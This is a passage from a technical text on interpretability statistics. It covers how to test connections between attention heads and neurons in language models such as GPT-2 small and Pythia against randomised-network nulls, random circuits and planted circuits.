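Wang made the first check for neurons, using the 2,066 pairs in GPT-2 small whose write and read directions have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5. He ran the model on natural text and correlated the two neurons' activations in each pair. The median absolute correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Strongly aligned neurons therefore tend to be active together, but at a correlation of 0.31, one neuron's activation accounts for only about 10% of the variance in the other's.

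The correlation doesn't show that the first neuron drives the second. Both might respond to French text because they both read the token embedding, and they would then correlate even if nothing passed between them. Random pairs are a weak control for this, and a better one would be another neuron in the first neuron's layer that responds to the same tokens but writes in an unrelated direction. If it correlates with the second neuron just as strongly, the alignment doesn't explain the correlation.

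The sign of the correlation, which is lost when taking absolute values, would also help distinguish a real connection from a shared cause. With a real connection, a positive activation in the writer should push the reader up if the cosine is positive and down if the cosine is negative. A shared cause need not produce that pattern.

Activity is harder to define for attention heads. A head's attention weights always sum to one, so it writes something at every position, and a researcher has to decide how large or unusual that output must be to count as active.

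### The writer's share of the reader's input

Because the residual stream is a sum, a neuron's input splits exactly into one term per writer, $r^\top x = \sum_c r^\top \Delta_c$, where the embeddings count as writers too. The terms can have opposite signs, so dividing one term by the total gives erratic results. A more stable measure asks how much of the variation in the input, across many tokens, comes from writer $w$:

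$$s_w = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r^\top\Delta_w,\; r^\top x)}{\operatorname{Var}(r^\top x)}.$$

The shares of all the writers add up to 1. A writer that usually pushes against the rest has a negative share.

Attention needs one adjustment. A softmax ignores anything that raises every position's logit equally, so only differences between positions count. Suppose a head is choosing among four positions, and the writer contributes to the logits through the keys:

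| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's contribution | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Everything else | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 |

The writer supplies 21 of the 24 units, but the head puts 81% of its attention on position 2 and would put 87% there without the writer. The writer's share computed across the four positions is exactly zero.

Large contributions can also cancel. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) split the MLP layer of a one-layer transformer into learned features. One feature responds to line breaks, yet its largest positive weights come from the position embeddings. Someone reading only those weights would conclude that the feature tracks position. But position information also reaches it through attention, and the two contributions almost exactly cancel, with a slope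 of −0.993. The covariance share would correctly be close to zero for both.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, make a similar measurement in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They split each attention logit into terms that pair a feature at the query position with a feature at the key position. They also measure how much each head contributes to an edge between two features $s$ and $t$:

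$$a_s\,a_t\,\left(v_t^\top W_{OV}\,v_s\right)A.$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the features' activations, $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions in the stream, and $A$ is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's. The weights appear only inside the brackets, so a strong connection contributes nothing if either feature is inactive or the head doesn't attend to the source's position.

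They tested this on a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Many edges carry information about "Aunt" to the first "Sally", and nearly all the strong ones pass through the same small set of heads. These heads play the same role as the previous-token head in the running example. The measurement covers only one prompt, though, and a head that is inactive on it may be active on another.

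### Patching a single edge

A writer can supply most of a reader's input without affecting the model's output, because the reader itself may not matter. Patching tests this by replacing the signal on one edge and leaving the rest of the network alone. For the edge from the previous-token head to the induction head, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the original text and on a version with a different token before the first "ley". Save the previous-token head's output from both runs.
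2. Rerun the original text, but use the output from the altered version when computing the induction head's keys. Its queries and values, and all other readers, still receive the original output.
3. Record how the induction head's attention and the model's prediction change.
4. Repeat with control edges from other writers to the same reader, and rank the edge among them.

The controls should come from the same layer, since heads at different distances overlap to different degrees. The swap should also change the stream by a vector of the same norm for the controls as for the edge. Otherwise a writer with a large output may appear important only because replacing a large vector disturbs almost any reader.

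Matching leaves few controls in a small model. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, so an edge has at most 11 controls from the writing head's layer, and its p-value cannot fall below 1/12, or 0.083. Drawing controls from two layers raises the limit to 23 and lowers the minimum p-value to 0.042. Random vectors of the right norm are unlimited in number, but swapping them in tests only whether the direction of the change matters.

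A small effect doesn't prove that an edge is unused, because other heads may compensate. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues removed a feature for the names of aunts and uncles from the keys of selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They had to alter about 3% to 10% of the heads to get this result, but needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that later heads normally begin attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. Running a patch with and without frozen attention shows how much compensation hides an edge's effect.

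### Interference weights

Some strong connections serve no purpose. Networks seem to store more features than their residual stream has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so unrelated features have non-zero connections, known as interference weights.

A short calculation gives their minimum size. Let the columns of an $m \times n$ matrix $W$ be the unit vectors of $n$ features in $m$ dimensions. The connection between features $i$ and $j$ is entry $ij$ of $W^\top W$. This matrix has at most $m$ non-zero eigenvalues, which sum to $n$, so its squared entries sum to at least $n^2/m$. The diagonal accounts for $n$ of that total, and the rest falls on the $n(n-1)$ connections between different features. Their average square is therefore at least

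$$\frac{n^2/m - n}{n(n-1)} = \frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}.$$

With 100 features in 20 dimensions, this is 0.040, so a typical connection between unrelated features has a strength of about 0.2, compared with 1 for a feature's connection to itself.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a network to reproduce its 100 input features. Only the 100 connections that link a feature to itself are useful for that task, and the other 9,900 are interference. In this simple model the useful weights are mostly the large ones, but in a more complex version useful and interference weights overlap in size, so no cut-off separates them. The researchers call these results preliminary.

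Turner and colleagues later found interference in a trained language model. They expanded their one-layer transformer, which has 2.9 million parameters, into about 331 million direct connections among tokens, positions, features and outputs. The largest connection from the token "IN" to an output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. So whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

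A weight's effectiveness is how much removing it would change the model's predictions, and its helpfulness is how much removing it would raise the loss. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other inputs outweigh it. Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness moves plausible upper-case continuations to the top.

Size was generally a poor guide, since helpful and harmful weights occurred at every magnitude. The trained model's loss was about 3.3 nats, and removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised it by only about 0.01, while removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Still, some features were easy to interpret from their largest weights, such as one that responds to Chinese text and mainly promotes the bytes that begin Chinese characters. A large weight is therefore a reasonable place to start, but comparing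 it with rotated weights cannot show whether it is interference, because that depends on which features occur together in the data.

A cheaper correction uses this information directly. Anthropic's interpretability team introduced it in 2025 for connections between features in attribution graphs, which trace how features influence an output. If $V_{ij}$ is the weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ are their activations, the corrected weight is

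$$\frac{\mathbb E[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb E[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

The fraction is the writer's average activation, weighted toward tokens where the reader is strongly active. A weight of 0.8 between features that never occur together drops to zero, while a weight of 0.2 becomes 0.6 if this average is 3. Turner and colleagues note that many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku join features that never activated together across millions of tokens, so the correction matters in practice.

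The formula can also misrank connections. Activations can vary far more than weights, so a negligible weight between two very active features may rank near the top. Inhibitory connections can rank too low. When the writer silences the reader, $a_j$ is zero, so the score leaves out the cases where the connection matters most.

### Connections that a whole-matrix score hides

The composition score can miss connections as well as exaggerate them. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) computed the score for pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that earlier experiments had shown to interact. These pairs did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

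One reason is that a head can communicate through a single direction while the score averages over all of them. Let $C_\ell$ be the score between the reader and the writer's $\ell$-th output direction alone. The formula for $C^2$ then becomes

$$C^2 = \sum_\ell q_\ell\, C_\ell^2,$$

where $q_\ell$ is that direction's share of the writer's squared norm. Suppose a writer uses 64 directions equally. One has a squared score 20 times the chance level, and the other 63 are at chance. The whole-matrix $C^2$ is $(20+63)/64$, or 1.3 times the chance level. If the reader also uses 64 directions equally, this gives a z-score of about 15 against random rotation. That sounds high, but among the Q-composition pairs that Wang classes as above chance in GPT-2 small, the median is 18. Among trained heads, the pair would look ordinary.

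Merullo and colleagues therefore split each writer's OV matrix with a singular value decomposition,

$$W_{OV} = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^\top,$$

and scored each of the 64 pieces separately. Each piece reads one direction and writes one direction. They applied this to the indirect-object task, in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "Ann and Ben went out, and Ben gave a key to" with "Ann". Inhibition heads tell a later mover head to pay less attention to the repeated name, so that it copies the other one. Piece 2 of the inhibition head L8H6 (counting from 0) had a composition score with the mover head L9H9 that was five standard deviations above the average of L8H6's pieces. The other inhibition heads were also dominated by single pieces.

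The highest of 64 scores drawn from a normal distribution would typically be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. But splitting the writer in all 28,512 candidate edges would produce 1.8 million scores, and the highest of those would be about 5 standard deviations above it by chance.

The researchers also checked that the model uses these pieces. They measured the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the top-scoring piece from one inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7% to 14%, although removing it from L7H3 alone had little effect. Keeping only the top-scoring piece of each inhibition head preserved a difference of about 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the intact model. Keeping only the piece with the largest singular value left 0.04, so the strongest output direction did not carry the signal.

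They also swapped the signal along these directions between pairs of almost identical sentences. The swap removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the original name and changed its answer in 35% of cases. These interventions change the input to every later component that reads the signal, so they are stronger evidence that the direction matters than that one particular edge does.

In the running example, the method found no dominant piece of the previous-token head L4H11 in its connection to the induction head L5H5. This may be because a previous-token head has to pass on the identity of any token, while the inhibition heads mostly indicate whether to avoid the first name or the second, which fits in one dimension. Whole-matrix scores suit broad connections like the one from L4H11 to L5H5, and decomposed scores suit narrow ones like those from the inhibition heads.

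Decomposed scores can mislead too. When Merullo and colleagues searched for other heads that write to L9H9, L8H3 scored highest. But removing its top-scoring piece changed the attention difference by less than 0.01. On web text, adding that piece's output direction to the residual stream shifted L9H9's attention slightly on average, but inconsistently across examples. The connection may serve another behaviour, which the researchers tentatively describe as finding relevant earlier text to copy.

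### Scores against known circuits

A circuit that researchers have worked out by intervention can be used to test measures of connection between heads. In GPT-2 small, 36 of the 144 heads are annotated for the indirect-object task. Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs of heads by each measure and checked whether the heads in the top pairs were annotated. Precision is the share of heads in the top pairs that are annotated, and recall is the share of annotated heads that appear in the top pairs. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises both over every cut-off for what counts as a top pair.

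| Measure | Queries | Keys | Values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection Kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 |
| Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 |
| Linear centred kernel alignment | 0.337 | 0.323 | 0.409 | 0.356 |

These areas also need a baseline. Each head belongs to 132 candidate pairs, so a random ranking favours no head and its precision stays around 36/144 at every cut-off. That gives an area of roughly 0.25, which shuffling the heads would typically move by about 0.04. The composition score averages 0.265, hardly better than random. It seems to detect some signal through the keys, but not through the queries or values. The Projection Kernel is well above chance for queries and keys and close to chance for values.

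The kernel also beat the composition score on average in two other models, by 0.268 to 0.141 in BLOOM-560M and by 0.251 to 0.190 in Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. Those areas cannot be compared with 0.25, because the chance level depends on the share of annotated heads in each model.

The test checks edges only indirectly. A measure gets credit for a pair of annotated heads even if they never interact, and loses credit for a real edge that belongs to another behaviour. Some of the annotations come from general scores for previous-token and induction heads, not from the indirect-object task. The kernel also misses some known links. It gives low scores to the connections from duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of an inhibition head, and none of these are among the top 30 edges for that route. Merullo and colleagues found a connection from a duplicate-token head to inhibition heads, but it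 runs through the values and is concentrated in two components of the duplicate-token head.

Wang tests edges more directly by blindly recovering L4H11 as the top K-composition writer into all five induction heads. Every reader that L4H11 can feed has at least 60 candidate writers, so a random ranking would put L4H11 first for a given reader at most one time in 60. But the five successes are not independent, because L4H11 overlaps strongly with the keys of many later heads. To show that the ranking detects induction in particular, we would also need to know how often L4H11 comes first for readers that are not induction heads.

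### Planted circuits as tests of power

Known circuits are incomplete, so an unexpected edge might be a mistake or a discovery. Planted circuits avoid this ambiguity. A researcher can compile a short program into a transformer's weights, or train a network to imitate a circuit chosen beforehand. Suppose the network has 50 planted edges and a test selects 33 edges, 30 of them planted. The test's power is 60%, and 9% of its selections are false. With only 50 planted edges, the power estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

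The more complex model built by Olah and colleagues is an example of a circuit trained to order. The network has to reproduce

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v),$$

where $A$ is a known matrix that consists mostly of zeros, but it must pass 128 features through 16 dimensions. The researchers counted a learned weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They then compared how well several cheap measures found the real weights, including a weight's size, its average effect and how often it had any effect. They point out that recall treats a trivial weight and a vital one alike, so they also added up the loss effects of the weights that each measure found.

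Compiled circuits provide the clearest ground truth about which connections are real, but they may lack interference and the directions that many trained heads share. A test may therefore perform better on them than on a language model. Networks trained to implement a chosen circuit can contain both, but training may produce a different circuit, so researchers have to confirm by ablation that the network uses the intended connections.

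A calculation can roughly estimate a test's power before anyone builds a network. In the earlier example, the stratum has a median score of 0.050 and a MAD of 0.004, and the cut-off is a z-score of 2.9. Planting one shared direction between two heads that each use 64 directions equally adds about 0.0002 to $C^2$, which raises the probability of selecting the edge from about 0.2% to 0.4%. Planting ten shared directions raises it to roughly one half. A test like this would nearly always miss a channel one direction wide, unless the heads gave that direction much more weight than the others.

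## Running the same analysis on randomised and partly trained networks

To check whether a method reports connections that don't exist, researchers can run it on a network that cannot contain them, such as one with random weights. They have to repeat the whole analysis, including the search over components and the fitting of any probe or mask, because each step can produce structure of its own. If the method reports as much in the random network as in the trained one, its findings may come from the data, the architecture or the method rather than from anything the network learned.

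### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. They ran a standard analysis, which tests thousands of small volumes of the brain for activity that follows the task. Some volumes in the salmon's brain showed statistically significant activity because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests.

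*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* borrows the name "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis produces an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. Its smallest example uses BERT, a language model from 2018, with entirely random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and computed the main directions of variation in each layer. Some of these directions correlated with whether the review was positive, at a significance threshold of 0.05 without correction for multiple comparisons. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted sentiment better than guessing.

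These two results need different remedies. The researchers expect the correlations to disappear after a correction for multiple tests, as the activity in the salmon did. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it holds up on sentences outside its training set. The random network's activations do carry some information about sentiment, but it would be a mistake to attribute that information to training.

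A comparison with randomised networks guards against that mistake:

1. Choose one number that summarises the analysis, such as the accuracy of a probe or the count of selected edges.
2. Randomise the network, run the complete analysis on it, and record the number.
3. Repeat with new random networks and find where the trained network ranks among them.

The rank of the trained network's result among those from the random networks gives a Monte Carlo p-value. Since every random network goes through the same search, the p-value already accounts for how much the researcher searched.

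### What each kind of randomisation keeps

Researchers can randomise a network in several ways, and each supports a different conclusion. In the table, a block is an attention layer plus the MLP layer that follows it.

| Null | What it keeps | What it destroys | What a rejection means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh initialisation | architecture and input data | everything learned, including embeddings and weight sizes | training produced the result, perhaps only by changing the embeddings or weight sizes |
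| Gaussian weights with matched mean and spread | average and standard deviation of each weight matrix | singular values and alignment between matrices | the overall scale of the weights does not explain the result |
| Shuffled weights | every value in each matrix, including outliers | the position of each value | the arrangement of the weights matters |
| One block reinitialised | the rest of the trained network | what that block learned | the result depends on that block's weights |
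| Rotated activations | distances and angles between activations | their match with particular coordinates and with the weights that read them | the result depends on particular directions |
| Shuffled labels | the network, its activations and the mix of labels | the link between inputs and labels | the activations carry information about the label, whether or not training put it there |
| Early checkpoint | architecture and everything learned by that step | later learning | the result appeared or grew later in training |
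| Training on a task that lacks the mechanism | general effects of training, such as shared directions | any reason to learn the mechanism | training in general does not explain the result |

Some combinations of null and method are useless. Suppose a linear probe is fitted by ridge regression, which chooses weights $w$ to minimise $\lVert Xw-y\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, where the rows of $X$ are activations and $y$ holds the labels. Rotating the activations replaces $X$ with $XQ$, where $Q$ is a rotation matrix. The probe with weights $Q^\top w$ then makes the same predictions as the original probe and has the same penalty. Every rotated network therefore scores the same as the original, so the p-value is 1 however much the activations encode. The same rotation is a sensible null for a claim about individual neurons, or about a later head that reads one direction.

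Reinitialising one block can make the result disappear even if that block had no specific part in it. Later blocks were trained on the old block's output and may fail on the new block's output.

The last null in the table is the most informative for an edge and takes the most work to build. For the edge from the previous-token head to the induction head, a researcher could train a network of the same shape on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it, with fixed probabilities. Once the network has learned those probabilities, copying from earlier in the sequence does not improve its predictions, so training does not favour an induction circuit. But such sequences are much simpler than text, and the network may not develop the shared directions that make this null worth building.

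Most of the other baselines need little compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* estimates that rotating activations, reinitialising a block or shuffling labels takes no more compute than a single run of the model and requires no retraining.

### Probes on 100 randomised networks

The same paper tried the test on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each.

For sentiment, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences and trained a linear probe at every layer. All the trained layers beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the fully randomised networks, though the advantage over those networks tended to grow in later layers.

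A trained layer can score far above chance without clearly outperforming randomised networks. Suppose guessing gives 50% accuracy, randomised networks average 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a trained layer reaches 73%. The layer is 23 points above guessing but only 3 points above the average randomised network. Its z-score is 1.5, and about 7 in 100 randomised networks would do at least as well.

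A random network can do this because it still gives each word its own vector. Averaging those vectors over a sentence produces several hundred random mixtures of the word counts, and a probe trained on these mixtures can learn that "awful" and "wonderful" indicate opposite sentiments.

Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, were most accurate in the trained network's middle layers, which agrees with earlier work. Only those layers remained significantly better than the randomised networks, and their margin was much smaller than their margin over a baseline that always guesses the most common category.

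The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations on their names. The researchers randomised the blocks but kept the trained embeddings. The raw embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, meaning that a linear probe explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates before any block had run. Random blocks lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks did only slightly better than the random ones, but by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations because the random networks' scores barely varied. So the trained blocks do add some spatial structure, but someone who looked only at the final layer's $R^2$ would credit them with a lot that was already in the embeddings.

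A trained network may contain information even if a linear probe reads it no better than from a randomised network. For example, a word's part of speech is often easy to read from the word itself, and random layers tend to preserve it. The trained network may preserve it too, and later components may use it. The test measures how much training added to what a linear probe can read, which can be zero even for information the network depends on. Training may also have reorganised the information into a form a linear probe cannot detect. With 1,000 sentences, a small real improvement can also be hidden by the variation between random networks.

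The researchers suggest that a property which cannot be read from the tokens would make a useful contrast. The signal in the running example nearly fits this description. Nothing in the embedding of "ley" identifies the token before it, so that information has to arrive through attention. An untrained head attends roughly equally to all earlier positions and passes on an average in which the previous token makes up about $1/j$ at position $j$. A probe might recover the previous token near the start of a text but would struggle at position 100, whereas a previous-token head supplies it everywhere. If the probe works equally well in trained and random networks, the texts are probably too short.

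### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Feature-level circuits need nodes before they can have edges, and researchers usually get the nodes from sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation vector as a sum of a few learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether the usual quality scores depend on the transformer having learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each:

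- the model at step 0, before any training;
- Gaussian weights with the mean and variance of each trained matrix, including the embeddings;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, as a control that should score at chance.

To score a feature, a language model writes an explanation of it from example texts, then uses the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens activate the feature. For the largest model, the trained and random versions gave overlapping scores, while the noise control stayed near chance, which shows that features can score poorly under this method. For the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably worse, which fits an earlier finding that the scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

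Random weights can leave interpretable features in place for a simple reason. Suppose an activation is a sparse sum of features, $x=\sum_j a_j f_j$. After multiplication by any matrix $W$ it becomes

$$Wx=\sum_j a_j\,(Wf_j).$$

The features have new directions, but the same few are active and by the same amounts, so an autoencoder can still find, for example, a feature that stands for the word "nature". In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues also saw signs that random nonlinear layers make activations sparser. They do not settle which effect explains the main result.

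The choice of null also affected the comparison. On several measures, a model with randomised weights whose spread matched the trained weights behaved more like the trained model than the step-0 model did. Heap and colleagues suggest that training changes the sizes of the weights a lot, so a researcher who used only the step-0 model might attribute to learned features a difference that comes from the scale of the weights.

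Researchers debated the result in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. Several replies accepted the finding but attributed it to the scoring, which favours single-token features because "activates on this token" is the easiest explanation to write and check. A random network still has plenty of these features. One commenter would not expect a random network to have a feature that tracks position in the text. Another offered to bet that features from random networks are much worse.

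Heap and colleagues' own measurements support that reply. They computed the entropy of each feature's activations across distinct tokens, which is low when a feature responds to only one or two. This entropy rose with depth in the trained models but generally stayed low in the random ones. So the autoencoders do find something different in trained networks, but the usual scores don't detect it. An edge between two features with convincing labels therefore needs separate evidence that training produced the connection, since a random network could also contain two features with convincing labels.

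Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They froze the features' write directions at random values in one baseline and the read directions in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" baseline, the write directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. On language models such as Gemma-2-2B, the baselines scored close to fully trained autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding known concepts with a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour.

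The soft-frozen baseline can still learn a great deal. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start $r$ can become $0.8r+0.6u$, where $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $r$. In Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, which has width 2,304, a random start is almost perpendicular to any given feature. Training can therefore bring the direction to a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature, while the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.021. The fully frozen baselines are stricter tests, although the unfrozen half of the autoencoder still learns.

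Their synthetic experiment avoids this difficulty because the true features are known. They mixed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder's features are the ones that generated the data.

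### Random matrices in place of heads

The same check works for methods that infer a head's function from its weights. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, multiply a head's OV matrix by the model's embedding and unembedding matrices. This gives a score for every pair of tokens, indicating how strongly the head promotes one token when it attends to the other. To test whether a head maps countries to capitals, for example, they take a list of country-capital pairs and count how often the capital is among the country's top-scoring tokens (the top 10 in GPT-2 XL). A head that succeeds for at least 15% of the pairs counts as a relation head. They tested up to 20 relations, including synonyms and first letters, and also tested whether heads suppress the answer instead of promoting it.

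With a threshold as low as 15%, a head might pass just because related tokens have similar embeddings. To test this, Elhelo and Geva replaced each head's OV matrix with a random Gaussian matrix whose mean and spread matched those of the trained heads in that layer, then reran the analysis. Among GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, the method found 250 relation heads with the trained matrices and 5 with the random ones. In the five other models, including Llama-3.1 70B, it found none with random matrices. If heads without a relation pass as often as random matrices do, about 5 of the 250, or 2%, are false positives.

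A calculation that treated the pairs as independent would not have predicted those five. The shortest list for GPT-2 XL has 36 pairs, so a head needs at least six successes. If each pair independently had a 10 in about 50,000 chance of success, six or more successes would happen roughly once in $10^{16}$ tries. But the pairs are dependent, because countries have similar embeddings and so do capitals. A random matrix that happens to send one group toward the other can therefore score many successes at once. Running the analysis on random matrices accounts for this dependence without requiring a model of it.

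The control has limits. Matching the spread makes no difference to this method, because multiplying a head's matrix by a constant does not change which tokens score highest. Rank may matter more, since each random matrix for GPT-2 XL is 1,600 × 1,600 and has full rank, while a trained head's matrix has rank at most 64. Multiplying random $W_V$ and $W_O$ matrices would give a closer match. Elhelo and Geva also used random heads when choosing the 15% threshold, so the low counts partly result from that choice. However, they report that the control could have justified a lower threshold.

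Their ablations provide separate evidence. In Llama-3.1 8B, removing the 19 heads with the highest country-to-capital scores lowered the model's accuracy on capitals from 89% to 22%. Accuracy was about 91% when random heads were removed instead.

### Connection scores before and during training

For composition scores, a freshly initialised network mostly serves as a check on the formula. The rotation null should describe random initial weights exactly, and a normal curve puts 2.3% of pairs more than two standard deviations from the mean on each side. Wang found 2% on each side in a randomly initialised network with the same shape as GPT-2 small, and 3% above and 2% below in Pythia-160m at step 0. Departures from chance in the trained models are therefore not an artefact of the formula.

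The same network could also test a rule for selecting edges. With random weights, every selected edge is false, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of selecting any edge. If its p-values are valid, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% should select no edges on a given route in at least 95% of random networks. More frequent selections would reveal a problem with the fitted tails. Passing this test would be less informative, because heads in trained networks share directions, a harder problem that random networks don't have.

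Checkpoints from partway through training show when that sharing begins. The table gives the percentage of head pairs in Pythia-160m that lie at least two standard deviations above chance, and the percentage that lie at least two below.

| Training step | K-composition | Q-composition | V-composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| 1,000 | 61 / 0 | 73 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| 4,000 | 48 / 17 | 66 / 8 | 22 / 45 |
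| 16,000 | 58 / 22 | 71 / 15 | 25 / 56 |
| 64,000 | 52 / 26 | 68 / 15 | 25 / 60 |
| 143,000 | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |

By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, most K- and Q-composition pairs already score above chance, but their alignment is weak. The median z-score among the K-composition pairs above chance is 4, about half of what two heads would get if they shared one of their 64 directions completely. We would expect this pattern if most heads were starting to align with the same few directions, and it would be strange to count it as thousands of separate connections. Wang does not test what the directions are.

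Pairs below chance mostly appear later, between steps 1,000 and 4,000, and become more common until the end of training. Wang concludes that the network learns avoidance, and learns it after coupling. The timing rules out the initial weights as the cause. However, some heads may still fall below chance only because other heads have moved toward popular directions that the first group doesn't use.

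In Pythia-2.8B the order is the same, but the share of K-composition pairs above chance falls from 80% at step 4,000 to 55% in the final model. A higher share therefore doesn't mean that a network has learned more useful connections.

An early checkpoint can serve as a null for a single edge because it already contains some of the shared directions that random networks lack. However, it is hard to choose a checkpoint from before the edge began to form. In the two-layer model that Hoogland and colleagues followed, the heads began to compose in the weights well before the induction pattern appeared in their attention. A checkpoint that cannot yet copy repeated text may therefore already contain part of the connection, in which case comparing the trained edge with it would make a real edge look weaker than it is.

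Researchers should also check that a checkpoint's weights match its label. Wang found that the public files for steps 0 and 16,000 of Pythia-2.8B contain the fully trained weights. Using that step 0 file as an untrained control would therefore compare the trained model with itself.

### Circuit discovery on reset networks

Methods that search for whole circuits have more freedom than a composition score, so they have more ways to find something in a random network. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) included an early check for this. It introduced ACDC, an algorithm that goes through a network's edges one by one and removes each edge if doing so barely changes the output. The paper compared ACDC with two methods adapted from earlier work: Subnetwork Probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep, and HISP, which ranks heads by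 a gradient-based importance score.

The researchers ran all three methods on the induction task, in trained networks and in reset networks that had lost what they learned. They scored each circuit by its KL divergence, a measure of how far its predictions are from those of the original model. All the methods did significantly better on the trained networks, so all of them were detecting something about the learned ability to copy. But HISP and Subnetwork Probing could also improve their scores on the reset networks when they replaced removed activations with zeros, and Subnetwork Probing could do so to some extent even with activations from altered text. The researchers take this as a sign that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

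Optimising a mask by gradient descent is a form of training. A graph with $n$ edges has $2^n$ subgraphs, and with thousands of edges, some subgraphs may produce roughly the right output even from random weights. The search can then assemble a mechanism that the full network never used. Testing the circuit on new prompts may not reveal this, because the mask can encode a rule that also holds on those prompts. The problem shows up when the search is repeated on a network reset to random weights, because any success there must come from the search.

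The same risk applies to methods that match a network's internal states to the steps of a proposed algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work showing that such methods can find matches in random networks, and warns that a flexible enough mapping can score well even when the network does not implement the algorithm. In toy models small enough to search exhaustively, researchers have found many incompatible explanations, some for random networks.

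The null has to include the same amount of search as the original analysis. If a researcher tunes the sparsity penalty over 20 settings on the trained network and reports the best circuit, they need to try the same 20 settings on each reset network and choose among the results by the same rule. Running the reset networks only at the setting that worked best for the trained one would give the trained network 20 chances to produce a good circuit and each reset network only one.

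## Comparing a discovered circuit with random circuits

Testing whether a result is specific to one circuit requires comparing that circuit with random circuits in the same trained network, because randomised networks only show whether training produced the result. If the circuit carries out a behaviour, it should match the full model more closely than random circuits do, and removing it should impair the behaviour more than removing random components does. Both comparisons are needed because a large enough random set of heads can also reproduce a behaviour when kept, or destroy it when removed.

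### Five tests of a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues gave an early formal statement of this approach in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). They score the model's performance on each input, for example by the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. To run a circuit $C$ alone, they replace the signal on every edge outside it with zero or with the signal from an altered text. To remove the circuit, they replace the signals on the edges inside it instead. Three of their tests compare the circuit with an ideal, and two compare it with random circuits.

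The equivalence test compares the circuit with the full model $M$ on each input. Its null hypothesis is that each beats the other about equally often:

$$\left|P\big(s(C(x)) > s(M(x))\big) - \tfrac12\right| < 0.1.$$

The independence test scores the model with the circuit removed. If the circuit accounts for all of the model's performance on the task, these scores should be independent of the full model's scores across inputs. That independence is the null hypothesis, and shuffling one of the two sets of scores gives the p-value.

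The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. The effect of an edge $e$ is the average change in score when they remove it from the circuit:

$$\delta(e) = \mathbb E\,\big|s(C(x)) - s(C_{-e}(x))\big|.$$

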